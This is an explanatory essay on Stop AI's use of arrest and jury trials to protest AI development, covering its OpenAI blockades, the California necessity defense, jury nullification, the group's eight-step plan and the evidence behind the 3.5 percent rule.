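# Arrest and jury trial as a strategy in AI protest

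## Why protesters seek arrest and a jury trial

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group, locked a steel chain through the front door handles of the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They then sat down in front of the chain and waited for the police. The group had announced that at least six people would risk arrest, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

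In a protest of this kind, called an arrestable action, people openly break a law, expect to be arrested and do not resist. Stop AI also used arrest as a way to get into court. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that the defendants readily admitted blocking the business and said they were going to court to raise awareness rather than to prove their innocence. In a statement, the group said it looked forward to the first trial in history in which "a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat". AI protesters have had very few trials, so most of the evidence on whether this approach works comes from climate protest.

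### The claim and the groups

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI more capable than humans causes everyone's death. The rough argument is that companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every kind of thinking, and nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. A system with other goals could come into conflict with people, who might be unable to stop it. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, explained the risk to KQED by comparing humans to the less intelligent species they have wiped out. The group often cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who has given a 20 percent chance that the AI now under development could "wipe us out". It also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Gazetteer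 SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026) repeats Altman's remark.

Other researchers reject the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, holds that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to keep control of it. The linguist Emily Bender, among others, thinks talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Because of this disagreement, AI protesters cannot point jurors to a scientific consensus as climate protesters can.

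Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 to demand a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI generally smarter than humans. Their plan relied partly on the 3.5 percent rule, an observation about how many people a successful movement needs. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful systems and stays within the law. The two groups disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI says in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* that Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal action.

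Stop AI modeled itself on two British climate groups. Extinction Rebellion, which began in 2018, sought mass arrests through peaceful lawbreaking. Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022, used much smaller groups and more startling acts to demand an end to new oil and gas licensing. Just Stop Oil (2026) describes one such act, in which two young supporters sprayed orange paint from a fire extinguisher over the Radcliffe Camera, a historic building at Oxford University. Reichstadter himself had protested for other causes before he turned to AI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and, two months later, spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

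### From arrest to sentence

Police in the United States usually warn seated protesters before arresting them. At OpenAI, officers told protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. The protesters stayed where they were.

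For a misdemeanor, a crime that carries at most about a year in jail, California police commonly issue a citation, which is a written order to appear in court, and let the person go. In a booking, which is more serious, officers take the person to jail, record the arrest and may hold them until a judge sets terms for release. Reichstadter was first cited, but after he returned to OpenAI in December 2025, apparently in breach of a court order to stay away, KQED found that he was being held in the county jail without bond.

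A prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges. Typical charges are trespass, obstructing a business and unlawful assembly. There is no jury trial if the prosecutor drops the case or the defendant accepts a plea deal. Some charges also don't carry a right to a jury. The US Constitution guarantees one only for offenses with a possible sentence of more than six months, while California provides one for any misdemeanor.

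Before the trial the judge rules on which witnesses, evidence and defenses the jurors may hear. The jurors then have to agree unanimously to convict or acquit; if they cannot, the prosecutor may try again. After a conviction the judge sets the sentence, and here a protester is taking a real gamble. In the San Diego Superior Court's *People v. Weber* (1984), an appeal by people who had blocked roads and trespassed in protest at nuclear weapons, one defendant had a 90-day sentence with 78 days suspended. Another had six months with a single day suspended. (The appeal judges upheld the convictions but ordered new sentences for the defendants whom the trial judge had treated most harshly.)

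### The necessity defense

Necessity is the claim that a crime was justified because the defendant committed it to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The textbook cases are a prisoner who escapes from a burning jail and a lost hiker who takes food from a cabin. It is an odd sort of defense in that it leaves the crime fully proved and asks the law to withhold punishment anyway. In California a defendant has to show that each of six things is more likely true than not. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard instruction for jurors, lists them, here in plainer words:

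1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm to someone.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant really believed the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Federal courts in the western states use a similar test. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* also states that the defendant must have reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm.

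An AI protester has little trouble with the third, fourth and sixth items. The obvious problem is the emergency. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the people who sat at OpenAI's doors, told KQED that she saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Even that is a long time under a law built around emergencies like a burning jail. In *Weber*, California judges refused to treat fear of a nuclear holocaust as imminent peril, reasoning that the same logic would let hungry people loot markets. They added that the defendants had other ways to protest, since lawful demonstrations took place almost daily.

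The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Protesters had splashed simulated blood around a tax office in Tucson to oppose American involvement in El Salvador. The court distinguished direct civil disobedience, which means breaking the law being protested (as at segregated lunch counters), from indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking some other law. It held that the necessity defense is never available for indirect protest against congressional policy. The court reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully chosen does not count as a harm, that obstructing a tax office cannot stop a war unless Congress then changes its mind, and that petitioning Congress is always a legal alternative, even when it looks hopeless.

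How much of this applies to AI is debatable. Congress never voted for superintelligence, so the first of those reasons does not fit OpenAI well. *Schoon* also does not bind California state courts. But chaining the doors of an office that was closed for the weekend stops very little AI research, and legislators could still act.

### What the jurors get to hear

The test for necessity matters to a movement as well as to its lawyers because jurors often never get to apply it. The judge first reviews what the defendant proposes to prove, and if the evidence falls short on even one element, the judge can refuse to put necessity to the jury. The judge can then exclude as irrelevant any testimony that bears only on necessity, which leaves jurors with evidence of a chain, a warning and a refusal to move. Kaufmyn guessed that her trial would last about ten days with the defense and less without it,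 Gazetteer SF reported.

Judges can keep jurors from hearing protesters' arguments. In *In re Weller (1985)*, another California case, protesters against the Trident missile had a witness ready to testify that the weapon made nuclear war imminent, but the trial judge did not let them present the defense. The judge in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI also excluded testimony about extinction scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, while Musk's lawyer protested that "we all could die". According to Just Stop Oil, the British judge in the Radcliffe Camera case ruled out two defenses before the trial and suggested that guilty pleas would let him suspend the sentences.

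Protesters who are barred from arguing necessity may still be able to argue, against some charges, that they honestly believed they were acting legally. Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, helped to organize mass entries into poultry farms in Sonoma County, and the trial judge barred all evidence about necessity. In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal agreed that the necessity defense was unavailable. But it reversed two of his three convictions because those crimes require a specific intent, and jurors should have heard evidence that he honestly, if wrongly, believed the law was on his side. One of the two was for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, a charge that Kaufmyn also faced. The ruling did not help Hsiung on the simpler charge of refusing to leave. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reported that both sides had asked the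 California Supreme Court to review the decision. In August, the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026) announced that the reversed charges had been dismissed. It is too early to say how widely the ruling will apply.

Jurors can also acquit a defendant who they think broke the law. This is called jury nullification or, often in Britain, jury equity. It is possible because jurors give no reasons for their verdict and an acquittal is final. Since 1670, English judges have had no power to punish jurors for their verdicts. American judges accept that jurors can nullify but try not to draw attention to it. The US Supreme Court has held since 1895 that judges need not tell jurors about this power, and in California a judge can remove a juror who refuses to apply the law. Nullification doesn't require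 a favorable ruling on necessity, but jurors do need to know why the defendant protested, and the judge who rules on necessity also partly controls whether they hear it.

A jury that hears the necessity defense may still convict. The *Weber* appeal covered two trials, one with a necessity instruction and one without, and both juries convicted. Two trials are weak evidence, but protesters who want a platform should probably plan differently from those who want an acquittal.

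### Four ways an arrest might help

Most simply, protesters hope that arrests will bring news attention. Arrests get coverage that a legal rally may not, and coverage can raise an issue's salience (how much it matters to people relative to other issues) even if it changes nobody's opinion. Reichstadter told KQED that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world". But coverage can focus on other subjects. *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, a report on the February blockade in the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress, was mostly about the death of a former OpenAI researcher, which the protesters had made a second theme of the day.

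Accepting arrest can also show that a protester is sincere. Anyone can talk about extinction, and the heads of AI companies do so while continuing to build AI, but someone who accepts jail is harder to dismiss. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting AI development, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Her willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she believes AI threatens human extinction. On a disputed technical question, though, the public may be more interested in evidence that the threat is real, which her imprisonment doesn't provide.

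A trial also gives protesters a platform, where they can call experts, question executives under oath and make their case to twelve jurors who have to listen. The judges in *Schoon* recognised this and disapproved, writing that such cases are really about "gaining notoriety for a cause". Protesters still depend on reporters attending the trial to reach an audience beyond the jury.

Finally, protesters can directly burden the target or the state. A judge who sentenced some of the San Diego nuclear protesters complained that they had stolen the police's services and the court's time (the appeal judges called this an improper basis for a sentence). The burden at OpenAI was slight because the office was closed and officers cut the chain. Three arrests are also too few to clog a court system, though thousands can.

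These aims can conflict. A prosecutor who drops the charges spares the state the expense, and also denies protesters the platform and the chance to show their sincerity by going to jail.

### Accepting the penalty

The best-known defense of going to jail for a cause is Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail", which he wrote in April 1963 after marching in defiance of a court order. King argued that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty", and that doing this to rouse the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law. The philosopher John Rawls set a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He argued that protesters show fidelity to the legal system as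 a whole by accepting the legal consequences.

Rawls did not require people to break the law they object to, so trespassing to protest AI could formally count as civil disobedience. It fits his account less closely in substance, because his protester appeals to principles of justice that the majority already holds, while Stop AI asks the majority to accept a prediction about AI.

A defendant who pleads necessity takes a different position from King's. She admits the act, denies that it was wrong and asks the jury to acquit her. She can do this without hypocrisy, because a person can dispute a charge and still serve the sentence. King fought his own Birmingham conviction up to the US Supreme Court, lost in 1967 and went back to jail. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, while Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF, "I'm willing to accept the consequences". Rawls himself thought courts should sometimes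 be lenient toward justified disobedience.

Preparation creates a harder conflict between King's approach and the necessity defense. King described direct action as the last of four steps, after establishing the facts, negotiating and "self-purification". In Birmingham, self-purification meant workshops where volunteers asked themselves whether they could endure jail. In *Hsiung*, the judges counted much the same preparation against the defendant. They reasoned that he was not responding to an emergency, because he had taken legal advice and his group had trained its volunteers. Quoting *Weller*, they wrote that people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions". By that reasoning, Stop AI's advance notice to the press is evidence against a necessity defense, though King would have recognized it as acting openly.

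## Stop AI's plan: repeated blockades, arrest and trial

Stop AI explained its strategy in two early documents. The *Stop AI Proposal* lists the group's demands and describes how it hopes to win them. It is undated but mentions a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The other document is an October 2024 forum post by Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers. He reproduced the group's press release for an upcoming blockade and commented on it passage by passage, including where he thought it was wrong. Readers, many of whom shared the group's fear of AI, then argued with him in the comments.

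Put together, the plan runs as follows:

1. A few people sit down in front of an entrance to OpenAI.
2. The police arrest them.
3. After their release they go back and block the entrance again, and they keep doing so until a court holds them in custody to await trial.
4. At the trial they plead necessity.
5. They win, and gain the legal freedom to keep blocking AI offices and data centers.
6. Their example inspires other people to protest.
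7. The protests grow to include 3.5 percent of the population.
8. The government permanently bans artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Ellen's post covers the plan up to the legal victory and the example to the public. The last two steps come from the proposal, where Stop AI relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. The group writes that peaceful protest by 3.5 percent of a country's population "has a very high success rate at overthrowing a tyrannical government". As the group describes it, the finding doesn't guarantee success, and it concerns overthrowing governments rather than banning a technology. A few lines later, the group drops the qualification and writes, "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development." To apply the finding to its own case, it calls the US government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI, then adds that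 it would prefer to be on good terms with officials.

### Obstruction or recruitment

Stop AI had two theories of how a few protesters could end the development of AGI. In one passage of the proposal, it claims that a small group could do so "very easily" by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centers, which would stop the work directly. In another, it describes civil disobedience as a way of "spreading the word" until millions of people join and stop the work.

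To obstruct a company, a handful of protesters must block its doors day after day. They need stamina, replacements, and an acquittal or at least very light treatment from the courts, but they don't need to be popular. To recruit millions, protesters need publicity and sympathy, but the blockade can end after an hour, and a conviction that makes the news might even help.

Stop AI never chose between the two, and its favorite precedent makes its position less clear. The group credits Just Stop Oil with ending new British oil and gas licenses with the support of "way less than 1%" of the population. That credit is doubtful, but if it were deserved, it would show that a campaign can succeed without reaching 3.5 percent.

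Ellen himself held the more modest view that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to the company's recklessness. He wrote that stopping AI development would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labor, hardware and uses that AI companies depend on.

### Four blockades in five months

Stop AI's event page for its first scheduled trial lists three blockades in 2024. On 12 September protesters blocked the road in front of OpenAI's offices on Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. The page names two defendants, Kirchner and Reichstadter.

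In the fourth blockade, on 22 February 2025, protesters chained the Third Street doors. Stop AI had advertised the day as a "legal protest", and 75 people registered. Golden Gate Xpress counted about 35 protesters, five of them at the entrance. After arresting three of the five, police opened the doors with bolt cutters.

These numbers are close to the most the group could do. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a hostile article with a useful chronology, cites a report that Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers.

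Four blockades in a little over five months, one of them on a Saturday when the office was closed, did not seriously obstruct OpenAI. Arguably, nobody has properly tried the idea, since the group said "repeatedly" and never came close to a daily blockade. But there are good reasons to doubt that a daily blockade would work either. Researchers can work from home. The computers that train the models are in data centers, many of them in other states, and Ellen conceded that a blockade there would probably mean sitting on private property with security guards at hand, whereas he believed that the Florida Street gate opened onto a public sidewalk. Even if protesters closed OpenAI, its competitors would carry on.

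The group soon stopped blocking doors. Techdirt lists further protests at OpenAI in April, May, July and October 2025. Stop AI (2025) invited people to protest peacefully in front of the office in April, from 4:30 to 6:30 p.m. on a Friday, and did not mention a blockade or arrests. By November, KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, was describing a monthly protest.

### What an acquittal would have won

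Stop AI wrote in its press release that if it won in court with a necessity defense, it might be able to block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content". Ellen restated this more carefully as the freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped causing increasing harm.

A commenter who had worked as a law clerk in an appeals court criticized Stop AI's plan and doubted that it would lead to a trial, because police and prosecutors usually find it easier to arrest and release a few peaceful protesters than to try them. Even if a jury acquitted the protesters, the commenter argued, the verdict would not bind any other court. Police could still remove them the next time, OpenAI could sue them for damages, and in many places a property owner may use reasonable force to eject a trespasser.

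Ellen accepted most of this. He replied that protesters were so far being arrested and released, but he would be very surprised if the authorities tolerated this as the blockades continued. If they did, he said, blockading would only become easier. He had himself doubted that one verdict could give the group "a free pass every time". He regarded removal by the police as part of the protest. He had not considered a civil suit, and he could not decide whether it would be a serious personal risk for the organizers or a great opportunity to publicize OpenAI's conduct. He noted that Kirchner had no money to hand over.

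The exchange casts serious doubt on the fifth step of the plan. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a win at trial never reaches the courts whose rulings bind other courts. Protesters can set binding precedent only by losing at trial and then winning on appeal. The animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung did roughly that, but he failed to get the necessity defense accepted. The commenter did allow for a looser kind of precedent, in which a lawyer cites one judge's decision to persuade another, or a prosecutor who has lost one case decides not to bring the next. That could matter in a single city with a single district attorney, but it falls far short of a legal right to block doors.

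It was also unclear which harm the blockade was supposed to prevent. Ellen wrote that the defendants would testify about imminent harms, "not just extinction risk", and he named several that he thought OpenAI was already causing, including its use of people's writing and images without permission, its energy consumption, disinformation and deepfakes. Citing harms that are already happening helps meet the requirement of an emergency, but it makes other requirements harder to meet. Writers and newspapers were already suing OpenAI over copyright, which is an obvious legal alternative to a blockade, and blocking a door does not remove deepfakes from circulation.

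### Orders to stay away

The third step, repeating the blockade until a court refuses to release the protesters, assumes that courts will respond each time with either unconditional release or custody. But judges can also release defendants on condition that they stay away from a particular place. A defendant who goes back can then be jailed for disobeying the judge before any jury considers the arguments about AI.

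A San Francisco judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest. In November 2025, he told reporters outside the courthouse he was willing to go to jail for his beliefs, KALW reported. On 3 December he announced online that he would continue to protest at OpenAI. Police arrested him there the next day, and he was held in jail without bond. His trial was due to begin on 5 December, but the court postponed it to 29 January, according to KQED.

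So one person carried out the third step more or less as written, though he was probably no longer in Stop AI by then. Nobody else seems to have gone back to the doors. Morgan (2026), who interviewed him for UnHerd, writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes and had since been acting independently. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the group's own account, which is that it removed both founders during 2025. However, KQED still called him a member that December, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group the following year.

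His jailing fits the recruitment theory, at least as a demonstration of sincerity, but it nearly defeats the strategy of obstruction. If a court keeps five people from returning after each blockade, a group of about twenty runs out of people after four blockades. The plan therefore depends on new volunteers arriving faster than judges can restrain the old ones. Stop AI's proposal gave an unusual reason to volunteer: "Our criminal records doesn't matter if we're all dead". That is persuasive to someone who expects to be dead in a few years. Most potential recruits, though, presumably think the risk is real but modest, and they still have to think about jobs and children.

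The courts were also slow. The group had expected its January 2025 trial date to slip by a few weeks, but no member stood trial in San Francisco until Wynd Kaufmyn in 2026, more than a year after the blockade that led to her charges. The delay mattered more to her than it would to most protesters, because she estimated that one to three years were left, and waiting for a jury used up a good part of that time.

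Kaufmyn was sentenced to a short jail term and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The order seems to cover even the sidewalk where police had told the protesters they could continue. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that her lawyer planned to challenge it. Kaufmyn said the organizers had in any case begun to turn from the companies to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". This shift is sensible, and it more or less gives up on obstruction. It is also awkward for a group that has argued necessity, since petitioning legislators is a legal alternative to blocking doors.

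### From a few dozen people to twelve million

In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. A group that can bring 35 people to a protest would have to double in size more than eighteen times to reach that number. Movements can grow exponentially for a while, and one that doubled every month would need about a year and a half. The count also includes people who only attend lawful marches, which the proposal treats as part of the plan. But there is no sign that the doubling has begun. About 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence in June 2026, and Gazetteer SF judged that the group had struggled to win support in San Francisco even as public anger about data centers grew.

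Stop AI's main reason for optimism was a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 63 percent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Ellen was skeptical, writing that it takes little commitment to click an answer in a poll with a certain framing. He expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue.

The group's demands also went far beyond the poll question. It wanted governments to destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely. It eventually wanted to phase out any neural network that took more than a trillion arithmetic operations to train, which a laptop can perform in about a second. The group seems to have confused a total number of operations with a number per second. People who tell a pollster they are worried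 about superintelligence have not necessarily agreed to any of these demands. After a ban in the United States, Stop AI planned to help the people of China and Russia resist their governments peacefully if those governments would not listen.

The best explanation in the comments of how arrests would bring in so many people came from a reader of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In Hallam's view, it does not matter much if most people dislike a protest, because even somebody who says "I support the cause but hate the methods" has thought about the cause. The few who like the methods are the ones worth recruiting, because they will do the hard work. He also expects the movement to grow unhindered if the authorities ignore the protesters, and to grow out of sympathy if they overreact.

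This mechanism is real, but filtering for the most committed people is better suited to finding two hundred organizers. It is doubtful that it would find 12 million marchers unless the organizers then did something with broader appeal. San Francisco's authorities also avoided the dilemma. They offered protesters the sidewalk, wrote citations, brought misdemeanor charges and told people to stay away, none of which is likely to outrage the public.

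Another commenter objected that the plan required a whole series of events to go the group's way. If each of the last five steps had an even chance, the series would succeed about 3 percent of the time, and even odds are generous for several of them. Ellen agreed that the group should not fixate on one sequence. He preferred tactics that had worked for earlier movements, such as civil rights, to "fragile cost-effectiveness estimates". This partly answers the objection, because not every step is necessary. A group can lose its trial and still recruit, for example. But his argument then depends on whether the earlier movements were similar to this one.

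### More than 99 percent

Stop AI's most criticized claim was its estimate, in the October 2024 press release, that the probability of AGI causing human extinction was greater than 99 percent. It based this on the argument that nobody can prove an AGI will never want something that kills us. The conclusion does not follow, because the lack of a proof that AGI is safe does not prove that it is dangerous. Ellen himself called it "a reasoning leap" and replaced it with his own argument.

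He argued, roughly, that an AGI would be machinery that keeps modifying itself, that no control system could foresee all its effects on the world, and that uncorrected failures would build up until conditions became lethal to humans. The figure is high because the period is long. If the chance of a fatal failure were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one within 500 years would be above 99 percent. Commenters replied that the yearly chance need not stay constant. One pointed out that semiconductor factories have failures all the time, but these do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. If the yearly risk falls quickly enough, the total can stay far below 99 percent forever. Ellen answered that there are basic limits on how well such a system could detect and correct its own effects, but he did not establish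 that those limits are tight enough to support his figure.

Whatever its merits, this argument is badly suited to a courtroom. The necessity defense requires an emergency, but the argument concerns an indefinitely long period, and Ellen thought that talk of "AGI in a year" made no sense.

The commenters worried more about credibility. One warned that readers would see the figure, find that only a fringe of experts believes it, and dismiss the group as cranks, whereas climate protesters can point to a large body of science. Another said that even natural allies in PauseAI would have to distance themselves. A third disagreed, replying that climate science does not particularly support the idea of human extinction either. This had not stopped Extinction Rebellion, so perhaps the public's view of activists has little to do with what experts think. That argument has some merit, but even when climate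 protesters exaggerate, scientists agree that the underlying danger is real, whereas the danger from AI is in dispute, and AI protesters who exaggerate it do so on the point the public most needs to be convinced of.

The press release also said that experts put the risk at 14 to 30 percent. That range combined the mean of a large survey with the median of a small one whose respondents were largely self-selected. One critic pointed out that the median in the large survey was 5 percent. Ellen, who had already criticized the range in his post, promised a correction.

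By April 2025 Stop AI had replaced the 99 percent claim in its press releases with a figure of 19 percent from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. This figure is also a mean, and the survey's questions covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, but a protester can defend it in an interview.

### A wider set of complaints

Stop AI's tone changed more slowly than the number, and in July 2025 the group was still announcing its protests under the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" (Stop AI, 2025).

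Stop AI had complaints besides extinction from the beginning. The proposal covers mass unemployment, deepfakes, surveillance, biased insurance decisions and the theft of artists' work, and the April 2025 protest was partly about who would control the income if AI took most jobs. But extinction was the group's main concern until it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in the fall of 2025. Hall felt obliged to warn people but thought that those who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Ellen, by then an adviser, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

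Kaufmyn, who sits on the group's leadership council, told Morgan that the new approach was a big tent, with room for people worried about autonomous weapons, surveillance, job loss and the resources that AI consumes. "We don't want the message to be all doom", she said. She herself came to the group after meeting Reichstadter and Kirchner at a protest in support of Palestine, and she sees AI as one more case of corporations running the world.

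The change makes sense for recruitment, because people who already protest about other things are much easier to reach than people who have never protested, and a lost job is easier to picture than human extinction. But it makes the 3.5 percent threshold harder to interpret. Someone who marches against a data center's water use may not want to ban AGI, so a crowd could reach the threshold without agreeing on the demand. The change also moves Stop AI away from the trial it had wanted, in which a jury would consider extinction and little else.

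Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring Stop AI through this period. After a violent falling-out with Kirchner, Stop AI wanted to strengthen its internal culture before trying to reach more outsiders. Extinction Rebellion has a practice for this called "regenerative culture", which aims to build healthy relationships through mutual care. Stop AI had started out by copying the British group's arrests, and by early 2026 it was asking how activists can look after one another.

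## The 3.5 percent rule and what it measures

The last two steps of Stop AI's plan rely on research about overthrowing governments. In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, and Maria Stephan, a specialist in nonviolent conflict, began collecting data to find out whether peaceful or armed uprisings win more often. They published their answer in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The 3.5 percent rule is Chenoweth's later observation, from the same data, that almost no campaign to change a government failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

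### What the researchers counted

Chenoweth and Stephan's dataset covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective, as Matthews explains in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020). They included almost exclusively maximalist campaigns, which aim to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Examples are the Danish resistance to German occupation, the Indian independence movement and the protests that brought down Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986.

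One reason for this choice was that researchers can easily tell whether a dictator has fallen, but could keep arguing about whether the women's movement has succeeded. But the choice left out most of what protesters in rich democracies do. Matthews found no campaigns for environmental laws in the data, no strikes for better pay, and no civil rights movements except the struggle against apartheid. The data included no nonviolent campaigns from the United States or the United Kingdom.

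Chenoweth and Stephan classed a campaign as nonviolent if violence was an insignificant part of it. This takes judgment, because many mostly peaceful uprisings include some people who throw stones or burn cars. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its full stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won major concessions but not its goal was a "limited success". Sources differ on how soon the goal had to be achieved. Matthews says within two years of the campaign's end, while Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists, quotes a stricter definition of within one year of its peak. By either standard, a movement that demanded a ban on AGI and got mandatory safety testing would not have succeeded.

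The researchers measured participation by dividing the largest number of people seen at a single event, usually a mass demonstration, by the country's population. They did not add up everyone who took part over the whole campaign. Crowd estimates are often rough, so a campaign near 3.5 percent could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The nonviolent campaigns were also about four times as large on average, which Chenoweth and Stephan thought was a main reason for their success. More people can join a march than a guerrilla army, and soldiers find it harder to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives and neighbors.

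### From "none failed" to "always successful"

In 1995, before the dataset existed, the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5 percent of a population could topple a government, and that no opposition would ever mobilize more than that, because most people prefer to let others take the risks. After the book came out, Chenoweth looked at the participation figures while preparing a workshop for activists and found that every campaign involving more than 3.5 percent of the population had succeeded. Chenoweth announced this in a 2013 talk.

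*Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, a forum post, quotes Chenoweth as saying in the talk that no campaign failed after winning the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent. The phrase is confusing because the figure measures peak participation, which may last only a day. Tanner (2021), in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, pointed out the discrepancy to fellow members of Direct Action Everywhere (DxE), the animal rights group that Wayne Hsiung co-founded, and admitted that the rule had been "essentially DxE dogma".

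As the finding spread, people began to treat a pattern in past campaigns as a guarantee for future ones. A 2019 BBC article, which TRANSCEND Media Service's *The '3.5% Rule'* reproduces, said that above the threshold "success appears to be inevitable". Extinction Rebellion made stronger claims. Matthews quotes one of its videos, which displayed the words "3.5% Participation = Always Successful", and a web page on which its American branch claimed that governments "inevitably concede or collapse". Roger Hallam called it "completely social scientifically illiterate" to say that the model would not work, but also said that this would be its first time in a Western democracy. Speaker's notes for the group's public talks lowered the requirement to between 1 and 3 percent.

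PoliticsNY's *Peaceful protests by 3.5% of the population is almost always successful* (2025) also extends the claim from changing governments to "radically changing government policy", which Chenoweth and Stephan had deliberately left out. Stop AI likewise applied the claim to policy change.

Nearly all the campaigns that reached 3.5 percent succeeded, but most successful campaigns never reached it. Harvard Kennedy School, part of Chenoweth's own university, mistakenly describes the rule as its converse, the observation that most successful movements tended to reach 3.5 percent.

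### How many campaigns passed the threshold

Chenoweth tried to correct these misunderstandings in a short paper in April 2020. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* calls the figure a descriptive statistic about a sample of historical movements, and "not necessarily a prescriptive one". Chenoweth accepts it as a rule of thumb but thinks momentum, organization, strategic leadership and staying power probably matter about as much as turnout. A movement usually gets 3.5 percent of a country into the streets because it has already built these things.

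The paper's remark that most successful nonviolent movements stayed below 3.5 percent also gives a rough idea of how little evidence supports the rule. A little over 100 of the original 323 campaigns were nonviolent, and about 56 of those succeeded. All the campaigns above the threshold were nonviolent. If most of the successes fell below it, then fewer than about 28 campaigns can have passed it. (This is only a rough ceiling, since Chenoweth's remark draws on newer data.)

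Even if every campaign in a sample this small succeeded, the true success rate could still be below 100 percent. If 20 campaigns pass a threshold and all 20 succeed, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 83 to 100 percent. A perfect record would not be very surprising even if the true failure rate were one in ten. The table gives the interval for three possible numbers of successful campaigns, first with no failures and then with two.

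| Successful campaigns above 3.5 percent | Interval with no failures | Interval with two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 to 100 percent | 52 to 98 percent |
| 20 | 83 to 100 percent | 71 to 99 percent |
| 28 | 88 to 100 percent | 78 to 99 percent |

These intervals are, if anything, too narrow. The calculation treats the campaigns as independent, but several of the best-known cases come from the collapse of communism in Europe between 1989 and 1991, when each revolution encouraged the next.

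Chenoweth has since found two uprisings that failed despite exceeding 3.5 percent participation. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined an uprising that began in 2011, but the monarchy survived. In Brunei, the sultan survived a 1962 revolt that about 4 percent of the population joined. Chenoweth discussed both cases in October 2025 with the economist Paul Krugman, who published the conversation as *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*. Both countries are small monarchies with powerful foreign allies. Saudi Arabia sent troops into Bahrain, which Chenoweth sees as a way to avoid relying on local forces who might have changed sides.

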